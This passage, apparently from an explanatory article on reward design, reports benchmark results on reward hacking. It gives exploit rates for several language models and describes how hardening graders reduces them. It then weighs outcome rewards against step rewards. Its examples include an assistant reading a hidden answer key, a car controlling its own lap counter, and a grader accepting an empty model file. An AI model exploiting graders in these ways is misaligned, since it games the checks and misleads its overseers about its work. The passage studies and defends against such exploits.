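Together, the measures cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. This was slightly better than if each measure had removed its share of exploits independently, which would have left exploits in about 1.3% of runs. Task success was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance.

In the two examples, hardening would mean keeping the lap counter outside the car's control system and storing the answer key where the assistant can't read it. The grader should also fetch each cited page instead of relying on the assistant's quotation.

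The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't measure the effect of hardening during training, when it would also stop exploits from earning reward. Hardening removes loopholes, but the models may be just as inclined to exploit any that remain. On harder versions of the jobs, with the same loopholes available, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening as models find subtler exploits, and treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the detection rules can miss some exploits. The study is also small, with 40 separate tasks per model, and Thaman does not explain why the baseline of 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' average of about 4.6%.

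### Doing without auxiliary rewards

The simplest way to avoid a faulty auxiliary reward is to reward only the outcome. Knox and colleagues cite two standard textbooks that advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not their ideas about how to achieve it. An agent rewarded only for finishing a race can't earn reward by going back and forth over a checkpoint. But this reward is sparse, and Muslimani and colleagues note that designers use sparse rewards less often in practice.

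How much this slows learning depends on how often the untrained agent succeeds. Suppose a language model learns from batches of 16 answers to the same question. If it answers correctly 10% of the time, 81% of batches contain at least one right answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% do, and almost all the computation is wasted. A pretrained language model can often answer some questions correctly from the start, while a car with random steering almost never completes a lap. This probably explains much of why outcome rewards have worked better for language models than for robots. Even so, language models can learn faster with step rewards, as they did with Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards.

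An outcome reward can also be exploited if its check is weak, as with the script that accepted an empty model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers, had the highest exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark, 13.9%. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, was 0.6%. The two models' later training differed in several ways, so the outcome reward may not have caused the difference, but the absence of step rewards did not prevent exploitation.

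For the race, the checkpoint rewards are worth keeping as differences in a potential function. For the assistant, the designer can probably start with the outcome reward alone and use the time saved to improve the answer key and the grading. If users want sources they can check, providing a supporting source is part of the task, and the designer should include it in both the task metric and the base reward.
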